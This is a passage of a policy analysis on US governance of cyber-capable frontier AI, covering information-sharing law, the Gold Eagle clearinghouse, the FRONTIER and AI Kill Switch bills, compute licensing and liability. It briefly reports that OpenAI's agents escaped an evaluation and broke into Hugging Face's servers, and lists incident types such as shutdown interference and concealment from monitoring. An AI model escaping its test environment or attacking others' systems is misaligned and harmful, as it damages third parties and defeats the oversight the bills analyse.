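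This law applies mainly after an attack, and it has little power over attackers whose governments protect them. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (2026) links the July attacks to groups backed by the Iranian state. When an Iranian group broke into water-system controllers in late 2023, the United States responded by sanctioning six Iranian officials, whom American courts could not reach.

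The act also requires intent, so prosecutors would struggle to apply it to a developer whose agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did when it reached Hugging Face, unless they could show that somebody at the company meant it to enter another company's systems. The act limits defenders too, because a utility that breaks into an attacker's computer to stop an attack may be committing the same crime.

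### Protection for companies that share information

A water company that spots an intruder can help others by sharing the internet address the intruder used or a copy of the intruder's software. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes many of the legal risks that might worry the company's lawyers. It protects companies from antitrust claims and some lawsuits, exempts what they share from public-records requests, and preserves trade secrets and legal privilege, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Sharing is voluntary, and the act limits how federal agencies can use the information.

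Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the law with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that got into US telephone networks. The United States shared what it learned with 80 other countries.

Congress has kept extending the law for short periods. It lapsed in October 2025 and again briefly in early 2026, and the latest extension runs until 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. In July the Senate failed to open debate on its own version, by 50 votes to 46, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep the House's extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Democrats who blocked debate cited Iran and the level of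 military spending, not information sharing. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has resisted a long renewal because he wants changes to protect free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

If the law lapses again, companies could still share much of this information. But their lawyers would probably advise them to share less, and more slowly, and the delay would help attackers.

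### The clearinghouse and wider access for defenders

The expiry date matters for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that President Trump directed the Treasury to set up in his June order. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon launched it on 14 July, and the White House (2026) promised to patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". Industry groups told House leaders that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without the 2015 law's protections, Federal News Network reported.

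Gold Eagle does less than the White House promised. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains that it collects vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates before they go into CISA's existing disclosure system. This is useful because 1,654 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger alone were duplicates, and maintainers will receive more as other developers' models find the same flaws.

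But the clearinghouse cannot order anyone to fix a vulnerability, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That assessment is probably right. Gold Eagle could become more useful if it also asked operators whether they had installed a fix, since software maintainers cannot see that.

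Mondaq's *White House Launches "GOLD EAGLE" AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that bank regulators may come to expect banks to use the clearinghouse's information. No regulator puts similar pressure on small water companies.

Anthropic has given more defenders access to its strongest models. Since 6 October, security teams and infrastructure operators have been able to apply for a Defense tier, which covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. A more restricted tier is for organisations authorised to test power grids and other safety-critical systems, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members. Anthropic has also announced a fund offering $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software.

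Large companies and equipment makers can use this access well. A small utility typically has one to three technical employees who cover several jobs, according to MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026). These employees may have no time to run a model, and they usually can't change the code in their controllers to fix a flaw the model finds. Most small utilities would benefit only through a contractor or a supplier.

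### What operator rules can absorb, and what they cannot

Operator rules work best against attacks that exploit basic neglect. Changing default passwords, taking controllers off the internet and practising manual operation help against both a novice with an AI model and an Iranian state hacker, and nobody needs to know which model the attacker has. Banks and large power companies can afford to patch quickly, and regulators can penalise them if they don't.

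Unless small utilities get help, a stricter rule would mostly produce fines that customers pay through their water bills. About 97% of US utilities earn less than $100 million a year, according to the organisers of a programme that offers them free security tools and training. The programme has $10 million to help up to 500 of them, or about $20,000 each. A former White House official, speaking at a conference that MeriTalk covered, put the number of water districts alone at about 100,000. Texas is running a free six-month pilot for its water utilities, and *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports on a new group that helps rural ones.

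Old equipment limits what even a well-funded operator can do. If the manufacturer will never release a fix, the operator has to isolate or replace the device. The operator also has to know that the device is online. On 17 November, almost four months after the July attacks, Securin still found 791 controllers of one Rockwell model reachable over the internet. Forescout found that about seven in ten exposed units of that model were connected through mobile networks, often using modems that contractors had installed, sometimes without documenting them.

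The hardest problem is patching quickly enough. A US grid operator can take 70 days to install a patch and still comply with the rules. If attackers need five days to work out an exploit, the operator could be vulnerable for the other 65. Regulators could shorten the deadline, but rushing an untested update into a control system may cause the outage the operator is trying to prevent. The operator can isolate the equipment in the meantime, though this is less reliable now that a model has completed a simulated attack on a control system from start to finish.

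At the current rate of repair, restricting a model can give operators only a small part of the time they need. In the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up, maintainers would repair only 400 to 700 of the outstanding flaws, and utilities would still have to install the fixes.

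## Who could be given the power to act

Restricting a model would give operators only a few more months, and no official in the United States has clear authority to order a restriction. The Commerce Department's export order in June had a doubtful legal basis, and state regulators can mostly just demand reports. Members of Congress, lawyers and developers have proposed several remedies, which differ mainly in whether someone could step in before training, at release, in an emergency or after harm.

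### The Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act

The broadest regulatory bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill grew out of a longer June draft, and Trahan wrote that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities had led her to support that draft, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

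The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as California's law does, and adds duties as developers get bigger.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report by the day of release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million, and at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; send Commerce regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
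| Very large | Over $5 billion, and at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether the precautions are adequate |

The revenue test is low enough to cover a heavily funded company that sells little, while California's $500 million test can exclude one. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act also closes a gap in the state laws. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out expert help with a cyberattack that a person directs. The federal definition includes help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. It would probably cover a case in which a criminal used a model to write an exploit and then poisoned 60 people through a water system. But the bill does not define a cyber weapon, and a model that only found a default password might not count as having helped with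 one.

Developers would still choose their own thresholds, but the under secretary would set minimum requirements for their frameworks within 180 days. The under secretary could use that power to make every developer treat one complete takeover of a simulated company network as a cyber threshold. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law because verifiers can change their methods as models change.

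But the verifiers would have to apply a loose standard, under which precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that saves software companies billions could pass with a risk that a hospital would find intolerable, and two verifiers could weigh the same evidence differently. The developer would also choose its own verifier, although Commerce could revoke a lax verifier's licence.

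*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, lists the rules, licences and reports that the under secretary would have to handle. Money is an obvious problem, because the bill as introduced authorises no funds and lets the office charge fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, about ten times the centre's present budget.

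### Emergency orders

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The potential harm must be about as large as under California's law, which sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

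The secretary could begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the secretary served one on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing and would get a decision by 10 April. The order would lapse by 15 April unless the secretary had replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and need new findings for each renewal. A court could not review a provisional order before then, except on constitutional grounds. An order as short as the 18-day one against Anthropic could therefore end before a judge considered the evidence.

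In other respects the developer would be much better off than Anthropic was in June. The secretary would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and bear the burden of proof at the hearing. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped the June order, because Commerce could argue that it had acted against foreign military-intelligence use, not an imminent catastrophic risk.

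Whether the secretary could use this power on a model that has only crossed a cyber threshold depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending risk, and does not mention an impending attack. If Anthropic had announced a general release of Mythos Preview in April, the secretary could have argued that the risk would begin on the release date, because hundreds of serious flaws would still be unpatched. Anthropic could have replied that Congress called this an emergency power, so it must require more than a dangerous product.

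The secretary would also need to know about the model in time to act. Verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours of identifying it, but a company below the top tier needs no verifier. That company's public report may arrive on the day of release.

### What preemption would displace

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. This weakens the argument California could make that SB 53 survives because its obligations are not new.

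Residents of these states would lose less at first than the dispute suggests. The federal deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, while California's is 15 days for most incidents, and no state requires a verifier to judge whether precautions are adequate. States could also still enforce general laws, such as consumer-protection and criminal statutes, against AI companies.

The greater harm would come later, if models improved and Congress did nothing. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says uniform standards are better than a "fifty-state patchwork", in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte. Both concerns are reasonable, but Congress's record favours Carson's, since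 the federal government still has no frontier-AI statute and three states have passed one.

Trahan has since moved closer to the states' position. On 19 November she published an outline that would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, creating a "federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). A week later, she had not yet published the new bill text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors.

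Courts would then have to decide which laws are more protective. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours but cover only the very largest models, making its law stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Congress could avoid much of this litigation by telling courts to compare individual duties instead of whole statutes.

### The Department of Homeland Security under the AI Kill Switch Act

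The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is narrower. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), through the director of its cybersecurity agency, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. If an incident occurred, the department could order a company to use that ability. Companies would face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

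The bill lets DHS issue an order only after it determines that a "covered incident" *has occurred*, which is narrower than Politico's (2026) description of the bill as covering models that the government deems too dangerous. A model could score above every cyber threshold in use, and DHS still could not issue an order until it determined that such an incident had occurred.

The bill covers four kinds of incident: interference with a shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, concealment from monitoring, and loss of control. All four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, shows how much that exclusion matters.

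| Test in the bill | The Hugging Face breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for development worth over $100 million | The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably met |
| Company offers the technology to third parties | The main model was for internal use only | Not met, unless OpenAI's other products count |
| Company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year | The main model earned nothing | Not met, unless other products count |
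| One of the four kinds of incident | Loss of control fits best | Arguable |
| Outside red-teaming or other structured testing | Began in an evaluation and ended on Hugging Face's servers | Disputed |

OpenAI could rely on the second and third rows by arguing that "such technology" means the particular model that caused the incident. That reading would nearly defeat the bill, because a model released in March 2027 would have had no revenue in 2026 and would escape coverage for most of its first year. But the bill also refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which suggests that a company qualifies through its commercial products and then has duties for all its large systems. A court would probably prefer this broader reading. If it did not, DHS could fix the problem, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

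The testing exclusion is harder to get around. The bill excludes red-teaming only "in a controlled environment", and an environment from which the models escaped was not controlled. But it also excludes "other structured testing", which it neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. OpenAI could argue that its agents were still carrying out an evaluation when they reached Hugging Face and, since it had told them to pursue advanced exploitation, that they were pursuing the intended goal against the wrong target. DHS could reply that an attack on a third party's servers is outside any test. OpenAI has the better argument on the wording, and DHS has no power to redefine an incident by rule.

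If the bill did cover the breach, OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell DHS after becoming aware of it. It announced the breach on 21 July, so the deadline could have been as late as 5 August. An emergency order would have come too late for Hugging Face, although it might have prevented a repeat.

Congress could solve the main problem by ending the exclusion when a system enters someone else's computers without permission. The FRONTIER Act already handles this better, because its critical incidents include loss of control of a model, with no exception for testing and no requirement that anyone be hurt. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. But the report to Commerce would have been confidential, and the bill does not require developers to notify victims.

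### Pausing a release above a stated level of harm

Neither bill requires a developer to submit a model and wait for approval. Just Security argues for a regulator that could test a model before general release and withhold it if the risk exceeded a stated level of harm, such as California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It compares this to a stress test for banks and suggests the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency as the regulator. Developers could train and refine models without permission, which would protect research but leave the regulator with no power over breaches during testing.

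A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

A regulator would still have to estimate deaths from a test score, which depends on guesses such as how often attackers defeat safeguards. A legislature could avoid some of this difficulty with two thresholds. A simple test result, such as one complete run of a cyber range, would start a review. The regulator could then stop the release only by showing that the expected harm exceeded the stated level.

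American merger law already combines a waiting period with limits on the regulator. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. To block it, they generally have to persuade a judge. Under a similar rule for AI, a slow agency could not hold up a model indefinitely, and vetted defenders could use the model during the wait. Thirty days is short for a difficult evaluation, so the agency would need access to unfinished models.

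The most restrictive option is an outright ban. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress creates a safety agency. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. Present models already have some of that ability, so the bill's reach would depend on how the criteria combine.

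### Licensing computing power

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips for months, and few companies make those chips or rent them out at that scale. Just Security therefore proposes that governments license training runs above a compute threshold, or make access to the chips conditional on a risk assessment.

A large training run is hard to hide because of the chips, time and money it takes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do at most about 10^15 training operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for nearly five months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

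A cloud company can see who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and how heavily those chips exchange data. These details help it tell one large training run from thousands of small jobs. It can also cut the customer off within minutes. It usually cannot see what the model is learning, and some customers encrypt their data even while the chips process it. The company could therefore report that a customer had crossed a compute threshold, but not that the resulting model was good at hacking.

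Chip makers know even less once they have sold the hardware. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents investigated it for months before the Justice Department took over the case, and that Commerce restricted exports to the company only on 23 November. Nvidia has since said that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Location checks would make smuggling harder, but they would not show what a chip is computing.

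Some of the largest developers don't depend on an independent supplier. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so a licensing office would need inspectors or reliable declarations from the company.

The threshold is the main weakness for cyber risks. Because the computing power needed for a given level of ability roughly halves every eight months, a model as dangerous as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would need about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, an eighth of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act requires a review every two years but lets the under secretary only raise the threshold, not lower it, presumably so that ordinary models don't fall under the rules as computing gets cheaper. The Kill Switch Act's $100 million test would weaken in the same way, because falling prices let a developer buy more computation with the same money.

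A developer can also save computing power by training a small model on a stronger model's answers, or by training it mainly on code and exploits. FRONTIER counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, but it covers only models designed for general use, so a specialised hacking model of any size could fall outside the definition. Training compute also excludes the computation a user devotes to each attack, although UK AISI found that increasing it steadily improved results.

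Compute licensing would work better as an early warning than as a way to decide whether a model can be released. A developer could register a large run before starting it, and the regulator could then schedule hacking tests for the unfinished model. Smaller models would need another trigger, such as a public test that any developer can run.

### Liability and insurance

Courts could influence developers without any official choosing a threshold. A company that had to pay for the harm its model caused would have a financial reason to prevent that harm. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let victims of hacking sue the developers and operators of AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring. Lawsuits are well suited to a case like the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI admitted that its own agents had broken in.

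Making a developer pay for an attack is much harder when the criminal is unknown. Suppose a model adds a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $5 billion. The expected harm is $50 million a year, so a developer certain to be held liable would buy any safeguard that removed the risk for less than that. If victims could prove the model's role in only one attack in ten, the developer's expected liability would fall to $5 million a year, and it would reject a safeguard that cost $20 million a year and prevented $50 million in expected harm.

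A court could make up for this by multiplying damages by ten in the cases victims win. But $50 billion would bankrupt most companies, and a developer that cannot pay has little reason to fear a larger award. A duty to keep records of use would help victims more if attackers used a hosted model, but it would not help if they used a downloaded one.

Insurance spreads losses that are too large for one company, and insurers can demand tests and safeguards before they sell a policy. But insurers depend on losses being mostly independent. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss, and attacks on them are unrelated, an insurer expects about $100 million in claims a year and will pay more than $200 million less than once in 500 years. If instead one model can exploit the same software in every hospital at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10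 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer would need about 50 times as much money in reserve.

The most worrying losses that a cyber-capable model could cause are among those that private insurers least want to cover. The NotPetya malware, which Western governments attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage around the world. Several insurers refused to pay, citing exclusions for acts of war. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies.

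Nuclear power offers a way around this. American reactor operators buy private insurance for each site and must contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, giving total cover of about $16 billion. Congress limits their liability beyond that. Frontier developers could form a similar pool, with premiums that might depend on how well each model did in outside tests. However, a foreign company that published its weights would be outside the pool, and a liability cap would shift the worst losses to the public.

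The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might risk verifying a frontier model. But a verifier that cannot be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be its main incentive.

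### The case against new powers

President Trump is the most important opponent. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, which he considers vital to global competition and the stock market, and has encouraged "self-policing". His administration's March legislative framework opposes a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and prefers existing regulators and industry standards (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026).

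This position is stronger than its critics tend to admit. A bank regulator understands banks, and a new AI office might understand neither banks nor models. Delaying a release in the United States may also give a Chinese competitor time to catch up. The June export order showed that an official with a broad power can cut off defenders on weak evidence. But each existing regulator supervises one sector, and none is responsible for a general-purpose model that can attack every sector. The June order is also a reason to replace improvised powers with published procedures.

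Developers of open-weight models have a more specific complaint, that they cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and critics said this would discourage open development. The Kill Switch Act partly avoids the problem by covering companies that offer a hosted service, and it exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. The bill leaves DHS to decide whether a company that both sells access to a model and publishes its weights must be able to stop other people's copies.

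Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, welcome Congress's interest but warn that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. They contrast the two House bills with one from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, that would give private actors control of a kill switch. All three sound like security measures, but the final decision would go to a homeland-security official, the Commerce Department or private actors, depending on the bill. Calling the subject cybersecurity does not settle who should decide, how much delay defenders should accept or how much secrecy the public should tolerate. It can also make an intelligence agency look like the natural regulator, as happened with the classified threshold.

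Developers have asked for rules too, and their proposals deserve the same scrutiny. In September, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for large training runs, and in December it proposed limits for the whole industry. Common limits would help the public if they stopped companies from cutting corners to keep up with one another. They would also remove the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI says it suffered by pausing alone. A large company can also afford compliance costs that might keep a smaller rival out. OpenAI's interest is a good reason for somebody else to choose the measure and the limits, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

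### Prospects in the Congress that begins in January 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. A bill that Trump opposes would therefore need around 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat supported it.

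A compromise on preemption used to look like the way to avoid a veto. Trump wants federal law to displace state rules, and Obernolte and Trahan offered that in return for federal duties. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would make the bill easier for Democrats to support but remove most of what Trump would gain by signing it. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

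Lieu also wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends on 3 January. It was still in committee in late November. Its Republican co-sponsor and narrow scope give it a better chance than a full regulatory regime, but AP reported on 4 December that members had not agreed on which ideas should go into a final bill. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress because voters are paying attention and states keep passing laws.

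Even a quick agreement would take time to have much effect. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 July 2027, Commerce would have to issue its first rules by 28 December. Large developers would have until July 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and very large ones might not need a verifier until the end of 2028. The emergency powers and the duty to publish a report on each new model would apply from the first day, though.

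### How the candidates compare

The table scores each candidate on the six questions. "Yes" means the answer would bind the developer, or the candidate could act without the developer's consent. "Partly" means the answer is voluntary, indirect or limited to some cases. Bills are scored as introduced, and the release regulator and compute licensor as their supporters describe them. The scores should not be added up, because the power to compel may be more useful than the ability to measure.

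| Candidate | Defines the line? | Measures? | Must be told? | Decides? | Can compel? | Whom does it reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, with auditors they hire | Partly: each sets its own | Partly: each tests its own | No | Partly: can change its mind | No | Partly: their own models, including in-house ones |
| NSA, voluntary review | Yes, in secret | Partly: needs the developer's consent | No | Partly: classifies only | No | Partly: closed models that developers submit |
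| Commerce, FRONTIER Act | Partly: states a level of harm, not of hacking ability | Partly: through verifiers | Yes | Yes, in an emergency | Yes | Partly: general models above 10^26 FLOP, including in-house ones |
| DHS, Kill Switch Act | No: waits for an incident | No | Partly: within 15 days of learning of an incident | Yes, after an incident | Yes | Partly: large commercial systems, not structured tests |
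| Regulator with power to pause releases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: models approaching general release |
| Compute licensor, with cloud and chip suppliers | Partly: computation only | No | Yes, before training | Yes | Yes | Partly: large training runs |
| Courts and insurers | Partly: reasonable care, case by case | Partly: expert evidence and insurers' tests | No | Yes, after harm | Partly: damages | Partly: defendants whom victims can identify and who can pay |
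| European Commission, AI Act | Partly: can challenge a developer's line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: models on the EU market |
| Coalition of smaller states | Partly: could agree on a shared test | Partly: public models, others by consent | No | Partly: each state at home | Partly: purchasing and market access | Partly: developers that want those markets |
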